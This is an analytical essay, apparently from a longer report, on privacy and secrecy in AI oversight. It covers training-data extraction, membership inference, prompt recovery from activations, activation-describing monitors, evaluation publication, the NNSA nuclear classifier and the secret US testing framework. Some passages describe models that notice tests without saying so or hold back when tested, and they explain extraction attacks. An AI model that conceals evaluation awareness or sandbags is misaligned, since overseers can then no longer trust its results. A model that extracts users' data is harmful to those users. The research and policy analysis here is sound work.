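As reasoning traces become less informative, interpretability matters more to overseers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

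Looking inside a model creates privacy problems because the weights can hold pieces of the training data and the activations carry whatever the current user has typed. Researchers have extracted real people's details in some cases, while the evidence for other risks comes from small experiments or theory.

| What somebody could learn | Access needed | What researchers have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
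| Passages the model memorised | Black-box, with many prompts | Recovery of real names and contact details |
| Personal text used to label part of a model | None, once somebody publishes it | Personal data in a large public training set |
| Whether a record was in the training data | White-box, for the best reported results | High scores on small models freshly trained on the records |
| A user's exact prompt | The model, plus its activations at every token | Exact recovery of short prompts from small models |
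| A user's likely traits | Activations, plus a tool trained to describe them | Descriptions that mention gender or occupation |

### How models memorise

A language model can learn to predict most sentences from general patterns. It can only get the digits of a phone number right by storing them, because nothing in the preceding text makes them predictable.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, review earlier studies of what makes memorisation more likely or easier to detect. Larger models memorise more, and rare or repeated text is more likely to be memorised. The same text can be both rare and repeated. A phone number in an email signature is unlike any other text, but an archive may contain hundreds of copies of that signature. Longer prompts also make memorised text easier to extract, so someone who knows the start of a document has a better chance of getting the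 rest.

This kind of extraction has worked on real data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out the passages it had probably memorised. According to KC and colleagues, Carlini's team recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, some with people's names and contact details, and later did the same on a larger scale with commercial chatbots. They needed only black-box access, so keeping outsiders away from a model's internals doesn't prevent extraction, although it makes it harder for them to find out what else the model has stored.

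Memorised data is also difficult to correct or delete. A clinic can find and erase a patient's record in a database, but a model's weights contain no separate entry for that patient. When European data protection authorities judge whether a model counts as anonymous, they consider how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data from it. If the model doesn't count as anonymous, a developer that gives an auditor the weights is also handing over personal data.

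### Examples that explain a feature

Interpretability researchers often divide a model's activations into features, which are patterns that ideally each correspond to one concept. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The autoencoder doesn't label the features, so researchers work out what one represents by running a large collection of text through the model, gathering the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and looking for what they have in common.

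Those passages can contain personal information if the training data does. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a public training set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. The dataset's creators had used a tool to blur faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed at least 100 million real faces.

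The audit covered the training set, not the labelling of features, so the risk that labelling exposes personal data is an inference. It is a fairly strong one, because ranking passages by activation works like a search. Few passages on the web contain a passport number, but if a feature responds to passport numbers, its strongest examples will be passages that do. A researcher who publishes those examples is in effect publishing the results of a search for personal data. Producing the examples requires white-box access, but anyone can read them once they are published.

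Older work on explaining AI decisions ran into the same problem. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, warns that explaining a decision by showing similar records can breach privacy when the records are real. People find these explanations easy to understand because they are concrete, but the same concrete details can reveal private information.

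Researchers could publish only the label, or replace the real passages with invented ones that activate the feature just as strongly. Either would protect the people in the data but make the label harder to check. A feature labelled "medical advice" might respond only to drug names. The original passages could reveal the mistake, but invented ones might repeat it because whoever wrote them already believed the label.

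### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given record. It can help overseers, for instance when a hospital suspects that a developer used its files without permission, but it can also harm a patient when somebody else runs the same test.

In 2021, well before large language models were common, Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that explanations of fairly simple classifiers could reveal whether a record had been in the training data. Suppose a bank's model explains a loan decision by giving a number for each part of the application, showing how much a small change to that part would alter the result. The model's predictions tend to be more confident for applications it trained on, so small changes matter less and the numbers follow a different pattern. Allana and colleagues found studies that used explanations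 to infer sensitive facts about people or even to reconstruct a whole training set.

Membership inference has been much harder with large language models. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, point out that many apparently successful tests had only detected that the members were older texts than the non-members. Once researchers removed such differences, the tests often did little better than guessing.

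Ranjan and colleagues' own method, G-Drift, looks at how a model reacts when somebody pushes it to unlearn a fact. The tester gives the model a question and records three things: its error on the correct answer, the raw score it gives that answer, and the position of its final activations along one randomly chosen direction. The tester then changes the weights slightly to make the model worse at this question:

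θ′ = θ + η∇L(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the question, y for the answer and L for the error. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step, for example 0.01. G-Drift adds this term, whereas ordinary training would subtract it. The tester then repeats the three measurements, calculates the total movement of the activations, and feeds all seven numbers to a simple classifier trained on records whose membership is known. The most informative difference was in the random direction, where members moved less on average than non-members (0.33 against 0.51 on a normalised scale).

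The usual score for such tests, the AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. Across three small models and three sets of questions, G-Drift scored between 0.90 and 0.9998. The best of six other methods scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

These results probably overstate what G-Drift could do to an ordinary model. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the member records to make it memorise them, whereas a record may appear only once in an ordinary model's enormous training set. The non-members were either facts from after the model's original training or questions paired with wrong answers. A model could react differently to a wrong answer simply because it contradicts facts the model has learned.

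Their classifier still scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on one set of questions when it used only the measurements from before the unlearning step, which adds to this doubt. The step therefore contributed little, and the classifier may partly have learned how the two groups of questions differ, which is the flaw Ranjan and colleagues identify in earlier work.

G-Drift requires the model's weights and the ability to alter a copy of them, so only someone with white-box access, such as a developer or a regulator, could use it, not a customer. Developers can make it less effective by training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any single record affects the model, though this usually makes the model less capable.

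### What a positive result is worth

A high score can still leave a tester with mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 candidate records were in the training data, and that a test flags 10 per cent of members and 1 per cent of non-members. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 others. Only 10 of the 109 flagged records, or about 9 per cent, are members. In general,

P(member | flag) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

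where π is the share of candidates who are members, t is the share of members the test flags, and f is the share of non-members it flags.

If the test flags a person's record, the chance that the record was used in training rises from 1 to 9 per cent. That is a real loss of privacy but far from proof. If the test doesn't flag the record, the chance falls only to about 0.9 per cent, so a developer couldn't use the test to reassure somebody that their record had not been used.

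How reliable a flag is depends heavily on what the tester knew beforehand. If half the candidate records were in the training data, as in the G-Drift experiments, 91 per cent of the records flagged by the same test would be correctly identified. An insurer who already suspects that a particular applicant attended a clinic is closer to this situation than someone checking names at random.

If only 1 per cent of candidates are members, the test can wrongly flag no more than about one non-member in 9,000 for 90 per cent of its flags to be correct. Ranjan and colleagues' final tests included at most 100 non-members per set of questions, too few to measure a rate that low.

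Weak tests are more useful for groups of records than for single ones. If a developer had trained on all 10,000 of a hospital's files, this test would flag about 1,000 of them, compared with about 100 if the developer had used none. An auditor who saw 1,000 flags would have strong evidence that the developer used the collection, even though a single flag would prove little. The comparison works only if the auditor knows the test's false-alarm rate on similar files that were definitely not in the training data.

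### Recovering a prompt from activations

Activations put the current user at risk, whether or not the model has memorised anything about them. They are long lists of numbers, and it would be natural to assume that turning a prompt into activations loses some of its wording. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for the standard Transformer design it almost certainly doesn't. If s and s′ are two different prompts and r(s) is the model's final activation at the last token of s, then

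s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability 1, given random starting weights and ordinary training. The activations change smoothly as the weights change, so the weights that would make two prompts coincide form an infinitely thin set, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. A random point on the sheet has no chance of landing exactly on the line, and training doesn't move it there. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same final activation.

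The proof shows that the information is there, but not how to extract it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, to do that. It needs the model itself and its activations at every position in one layer. The activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the matching activation, then moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million attempts, and SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose likely candidates first.

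It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the smallest version of GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every 10-token prompt from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in about two and nine minutes respectively.

The paper demonstrates extraction, but only from short prompts and small models, and with access to everything the algorithm needs. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work. The guarantee also holds only when errors in the activations are small, so adding noise might protect the prompt, but it would make the activations less useful to an overseer.

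An ordinary customer can't attempt any of this. An attacker might get hold of activations through a leaked cache of intermediate results, which a service keeps to save time, or through a system that runs a model across several computers. An outside evaluator with white-box access might receive them from the developer.

Suppose a developer masks patients' names in a set of conversations but also supplies the activations from the original versions. An evaluator who had the model could work out the names from them. People made the same mistake with encrypted reasoning in public logs. The developer could more safely run the masked conversations through the model again and supply the new activations. But the model might behave differently without the names, and an evaluator investigating an incident would no longer be looking at the computation that caused it.

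Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations should have the same data protection duties as someone who holds the prompts. They contrast their view with a 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. Even if that argument is right about weights, it doesn't cover the activations from a particular conversation.

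Their position is convincing for a full set of activations but less so for what a monitor derives from them. A developer could protect users much better by keeping only the scores from a linear probe and deleting the activations. However, if somebody later built a better probe, the developer could not run it on the deleted activations.

### Suppressing personal data from the inside

The methods that expose personal data can also help a developer contain it. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the features a model uses to write email addresses, then suppresses them. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, on the Enron emails, a public collection of real company messages. They tried to extract addresses with 13,200 prompts such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". Gemma gave the correct address for 5.15 per cent of the prompts,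 or about 680.

Frikha and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of Gemma to find where it represents email addresses, and chose the layer whose probe best distinguished text with addresses from text without. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on that layer. One defence sets the features most active on email addresses to zero while the model writes. Another steers those features away from the direction associated with addresses.

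| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Prompts that leaked an address (%) | Average score on three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.15 | 58.77 |
| Autoencoder added, no defence | 5.15 | 58.52 |
| 2,000 features set to zero | 0.01 | 58.05 |
| Selected features steered | 0.0 | 58.19 |
| 2,000 raw activations set to zero, no autoencoder | 0.01 | 55.40 |

Frikha and colleagues report that leakage fell to as low as 0.0 per cent while the model kept over 99.4 per cent of its utility. For Gemma, that utility figure is relative to the model with the autoencoder already added. Relative to the original model, Gemma kept 99.0 per cent of its utility, so the loss was still small. Setting raw activations to zero stopped the leaks equally well but reduced utility by more than three points, so separating the features first helped preserve utility. On Llama 2 7B, setting 2,000 features to zero also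 eliminated the leaks.

The three benchmarks test general knowledge, science and everyday physical reasoning. None of them requires the model to write an email address, so a model that had lost that ability could still score well. An assistant needs the ability to add a colleague to a message. The experiment also covered no other kind of personal data.

A more basic limit is that the defence changes the model's activations as it writes but not its weights, so the addresses probably remain stored. A black-box user can't extract them with these prompts, but anyone who has the weights can switch the defence off. The defence is therefore useful for a public chatbot, but much less useful for a model whose weights the developer publishes or an attacker steals.

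The researchers also needed personal data to find the features to set to zero, and used 1,538 passages from the Enron emails. When they used only 1 per cent of the passages, about 15, leakage was 0.05 per cent instead of 0.03. A developer may therefore need very few real people's messages to build such a defence, and could reasonably try invented ones.

### Monitors that turn activity into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Unlike a probe, these tools can report almost anything, which makes them more useful to an overseer but harder to reconcile with users' privacy.

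Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's version. It consists of two models, which start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second, AR, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

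‖h − AR(z)‖²,

so the first model learns to write descriptions that preserve as much of the activation as possible. Nothing in this formula distinguishes information about the model's plans from information about the user.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't mention it. The tool's descriptions also contained traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions showed that it had come to treat the user as a native Russian speaker on flimsy evidence. This finding was useful for safety because it led the team to faulty training data. If the user had been a real customer, however, the descriptions would also have recorded a guess about their background.

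Descriptions of a model's activations sometimes quote the user's text word for word. Each description is under 500 tokens, too short to reproduce a long conversation, but a monitor can sample many activations. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 points in each transcript, including transcripts from users who had opted in to training on their data. At that rate, one conversation could produce up to 25,000 tokens of descriptions, possibly more than the conversation itself.

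Some of the commentary is false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points were more likely to be true. Such errors would be more serious in a monitor's file on a real person. For example, a tool might turn a conversation about tiredness into a diagnosis that nobody had given. To check the diagnosis, a reviewer would have to read the original conversation, which would expose more of the user's data.

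In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and adapted the method to long transcripts. This should help overseers and prevent some invented details about users, but a more accurate tool will also reveal more true details about them.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. An auditor might ask whether the model is treating the conversation as an evaluation, and someone with other aims could ask whether the user is ill. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that any monitor that reads text can read the output of either tool, so developers can easily connect them to existing systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the oracles they trained could make confident false claims, and that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores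 by up to 10 points. An oracle's answer about a user's health would therefore be unreliable as well as sensitive.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against sceptics' suspicion that these tools mostly rewrite the text the model is processing. It used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When three of these models received identical text, the tool produced a different answer for each, so it must have drawn on something other than the text. If the sceptics were right, an overseer would learn nothing new from the tools, and the user would lose privacy for no benefit.

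That also means the tools can reveal what a model learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Even with general prompts, such as a question about the model's hidden goal, the descriptions sometimes named the study, although the tool's own training texts never mentioned it. The tool had started as a copy of that model, so it may already have contained some of that knowledge. The experiment did not involve personal records, but the result suggests that an auditor could come across memorised information about a real person while looking for something else.

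No published study seems to have measured how much these tools disclose about real users. Anthropic's paper uses user traits to check that the descriptions are informative, but doesn't measure the privacy risk. A developer could measure it with consenting users by counting the personal details in the descriptions and recording whether the user stated each one, the model inferred it, or the tool made it up. The inferred details matter most, because masking the transcript would not remove them and the user may not know they exist.

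Until somebody measures this, developers have good reason to treat the descriptions as at least as sensitive as the conversations they come from. As with traces, they could delete unflagged descriptions quickly. For flagged cases, a human reviewer would need both the description and the conversation, because the description could include things the model never considered or the user never said.

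## Publishing evaluations of dangerous capabilities

When a developer tests whether its model can help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer, people outside the company need the results. Governments may have to decide whether to restrict the model, and hospitals may have to decide whether their defences are good enough. But a report detailed enough for them to check the results may also help an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such detail an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm if it spreads.

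An evaluation report can release four kinds of material, which don't carry the same risk.

| What the report releases | What a scientist gains | What a rival developer gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Can repeat the test and find badly written questions | Can test its own model, or train on the questions to score higher | Learns which steps experts consider difficult |
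| Model answers | Can check the grading | Gets training material | Gets the dangerous content itself wherever the model was right |
| Scores | Can compare models and follow trends | Learns where it stands | Learns which model is most worth misusing or stealing |
| Details of safeguards and their failures | Can repeat the attack and check the fix | Can look for the same weakness in its own model | Gets a way past the safeguard until the developer closes it |

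A model's answers are usually the most dangerous part of an evaluation to publish, and they stay dangerous because a correct answer about making a toxin remains correct even after the developer repairs the model's safeguards. An account of how a safeguard failed is mostly harmless once the developer has repaired it, though the same trick may still work on another company's model.

Scores are the safest part of an evaluation to publish, but they prove little on their own. If a developer reports only that its model got 60 per cent on a secret test of weapons knowledge, readers can't tell whether the questions were hard, whether the graders were right, or whether someone could have found the same answers in a library book.

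### When the test ends up in the training data

Publication can also ruin the test. Developers train models on text from the web, so published questions and answers tend to find their way into later models, which researchers call contamination. The score then partly measures memory. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of a test's problems unaided, and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. Its score will be

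s = c + (1 − c)a.

A model that can solve 40 per cent of the problems and has memorised 30 per cent of the answers scores 58 per cent. The score alone would not distinguish it from a more capable model that had never seen the test.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was asked to exploit known flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published. The score still reflects what the model can supply, because a user can get a memorised walkthrough out of it as easily as an original one. But the score is a poor guide to the model's ability to exploit a flaw nobody has written about, which is more worrying.

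Published tests may also teach models what a test looks like, which may have contributed to Claude Mythos 5.2's tendency to consider whether it was being evaluated. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a model that recognises a test and holds back looks safer than it is. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Some test makers put a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file of a test. A developer can then search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. A tester can also give a finished model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. Because the string is random, the model can't work out the second half, so a correct completion means that the string was in the training data.

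Filtering a test out of training data works only if the developer searches for the string, and it misses questions that somebody has copied to a forum without it. Asking a model to complete the string doesn't reliably show whether the model saw the questions. It may have seen them without memorising the string, or it may have learned the string from people who quoted it on its own.

Keeping the questions private is more reliable. A tester can also run a private test alongside a public one of similar difficulty. If a model does much better on the public one, it has probably memorised some of the answers. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. And if the tester runs it through a developer's ordinary service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so the test is no longer entirely private.

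Carlini and colleagues instead had Mythos Preview search real software for flaws that nobody had reported, so its training data couldn't have included a report of any flaw it found. This protects against contamination about as well as a tester could want, but it produces the results that are least safe to publish.

### The nuclear classifier

Even the right questions to ask a model about nuclear weapons may be secret. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

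After about a year of testing, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic started building a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, explains how they did it even though the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

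The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that might distinguish an interest in weapons from an interest in energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a security level that Anthropic's staff could access, and they turned it into the classifier. Anthropic then generated more than 300 test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. A spokesperson told FedScoop, for *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, that the company had invented the prompts rather than use real conversations, to protect privacy.

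According to figures Anthropic published, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

The test produced no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. The misses were 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were weapons queries. If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Having no false alarms among 80 prompts is a good result, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb the true rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. Hardly any real users who ask about nuclear matters are building a weapon, so at that false-alarm rate most alarms would be false.

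The classifier raised false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rate for real traffic.

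The public account omitted the warning signs and anything the NNSA had gotten out of Claude. Readers therefore learned how well the filter works on invented prompts, but not how dangerous the model would be without it. That is fairly useful to a customer who wants to know whether a chemistry or physics student will get blocked, but much less useful to someone judging whether Anthropic should have released the model.

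Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum so they could build similar filters. Sharing the work this way can help competitors without making it available to attackers.

### Proving a discovery without revealing it

Software flaws are different because describing one does little harm once the program's maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. When Carlini and colleagues published their report on 7 April 2026, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so the report leaves out the details of nearly all of them.

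It does include many scores. In a test based on flaws in the browser Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. The test used a copy of part of the browser without some of its normal defences, so these exploits would not have worked against an ordinary user without changes.

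A separate evaluation, reproduced by OODA Loop as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also reports the general result without instructions for carrying out the attacks. In controlled tests, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. But few outsiders could repeat any of these tests, because Anthropic initially gave the model to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

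To make some of the withheld claims checkable later, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of 15 documents. Each hash is the fingerprint that a hash function H produces from a secret document m,

h = H(m).

The developer publishes the fingerprint h now and keeps the text m secret. Once the flaw is fixed, the developer publishes m, and anyone can run it through the same function and check whether the result matches h. Changing a single comma in m would give a completely different fingerprint.

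This works because a good hash function has two properties. Nobody can feasibly work out an unknown document from its fingerprint h, so publishing h doesn't reveal the flaw. It is also infeasible to find two different documents with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't swap in a better document afterwards. With the 224-bit function that Anthropic used, finding such a pair by the best general method would take about 2¹¹² attempts, which is too many to carry out.

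An outsider can still discover a short secret by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the published hash. If the document contained only "yes" or "no", this would take at most two attempts. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the document before hashing it, and to reveal both later. This matters less for a full report on a software flaw, which is hard to guess anyway.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash commitment shows nothing about the contents of the files, which could be empty. Once Anthropic publishes a file, the hash proves only that the company had it by 7 April. Readers can then judge from the document whether the flaw was real and serious, but not whether the model found it without human help.

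Publishing a hash doesn't force a developer to reveal the document behind it, so a dishonest developer could commit to a hundred predictions and reveal only the ones that came true. Anthropic partly guards against this by stating what type of flaw each hash represents and promising to release every listed document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

The larger problem is that 15 hashes can't support the claim by Carlini and colleagues that the model found thousands of severe flaws. Their main evidence for the total is a check of 198 of the model's reports by security professionals hired by Anthropic. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level in 98 per cent. If these reports are typical, the total is plausible. However, Carlini and colleagues don't explain how Anthropic chose the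 198 reports, and outsiders can't pick their own sample from the rest.

### The American framework

The US government has gone further than withholding answers or flaws. It has refused to publish the framework under which it tests models.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, along with a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated copy of the order, the researcher James Sanders calls the classified process unusual because evaluators routinely publish their methods and results, though they often keep their questions secret.

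Leading American companies had already agreed to let a group overseen by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026). Within days of the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of them. The Republican senator Ted Budd objected in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. His example suggests that the details of a weak safeguard can be as useful to the people relying on it as to somebody who wants to break it.

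The order classified the benchmark and the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", but not the framework itself. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, and many observers expected to read it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the administration went through the framework with invited companies, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that nobody else would get the details.

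Some leaked anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art".

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group says it acted because the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

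The group then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government declined to release the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the government is withholding.

| Records withheld in full | Pages | Government's grounds |
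|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection of internal advice |
| A draft executive order covering the legal authority | 7 | Protection of internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

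The government argues that it can't separate out even part of these records for release. The national security exemption it cites applies to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds by early November.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives one argument for secrecy, that malicious actors could use a detailed benchmark of attacking skills as a "roadmap" for evaluating or improving their own systems. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also train or present a model to score just below it. And a thief could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to decide where to try to steal it. That risk is a better reason to withhold the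 46 pages of messages than to withhold the framework.

Critics mostly accept that the government should keep some of this secret. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute agrees that published evaluations shouldn't include anything that would help with a cyberattack. But he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. In his view, a government evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which it can't do if nobody can examine it. People may also suspect that the government approved a model out of favouritism or blocked it because of a grudge.

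*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The letter comes from 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Campus Technology points out that customers won't know which tests a model was given or what counted as passing.

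The critics have the stronger argument about the framework. The large developers have the strongest motive to tune a model to the rules, and they have already seen them. Secrecy therefore keeps everyone else from checking the framework without stopping those developers from gaming it. The nuclear classifier also makes the government's position harder to defend. It drew on some of the most closely guarded information, and Anthropic could still publish a description of the method and the error rates. It is hard to see why a definition of "state of the art" should need more protection than that.

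The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is much stronger, because its questions could help an attacker and publishing them would contaminate the test.

The government could publish more in several ways without releasing any of the benchmark's test questions. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary. One fellow in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

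Sanders warns that a classified process gives the government more leeway over which models to cover, so people have to trust it to decide properly. A hash commitment could help. Before testing any model, the agencies could publish a hash of the threshold with a random value added. An inspector or a judge could later confirm that they hadn't moved the threshold to suit a favoured company. This would show only that the threshold was the same for everyone, not that it was sensible.

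### How much publication helps attackers

For some material, nobody needs an experiment. A working exploit for an unfixed flaw helps an attacker, and so does a correct recipe.

Even a published fix can help attackers, and Carlini and colleagues come close to measuring how much. They gave Mythos Preview only a known flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote working exploits by itself. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One of the more difficult exploits took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000. Attackers can use such an exploit against anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix.

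The benefit depends on the reader's tools. Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded at writing exploits on its own, so the same public information would have been far less useful to someone relying on that model. A detail that was safe to publish in 2025 may not be safe now, so developers would do well to review old reports as well as new ones. But these experiments don't show how much an attacker gains from an evaluation report, because they used published fixes, which software makers have to release because users need them.

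On that question, arguments over the American framework have been based on judgement. Campus Technology gives no figures for its roadmap argument, and Londoño gives none when conceding the point about cyberattacks. The government's letter of 30 October says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which is a prediction about a document the public can't see.

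Researchers could test whether publishing an evaluation report helps attackers by having two groups of equally skilled people, or two sets of AI agents, attack the same target in a closed environment after only one of them has read the report. They could then repeat the test with the scores alone, with the scores and methods, and with the sample questions added. If the scores and methods made no difference, it would be hard to justify withholding them on the ground that they help attackers. But a small experiment could easily miss a benefit that only the most capable attackers would get, so a government worried about foreign intelligence services would have some reason not to be reassured.

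## Redacted documents and who checks the redactions

Anthropic removed some of the text from its 186-page risk report of August 2026 before publishing it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that Anthropic withheld details of weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data. That reason is sensible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could make the same redactions, and a reader of the public version couldn't tell which had happened. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

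A developer can't remove this doubt by wording the public version more carefully, so someone else has to read the redacted text. Courts, regulators and outside reviewers all do this in some form, but they differ in what they can see and what they can do when a redaction looks wrong.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more.

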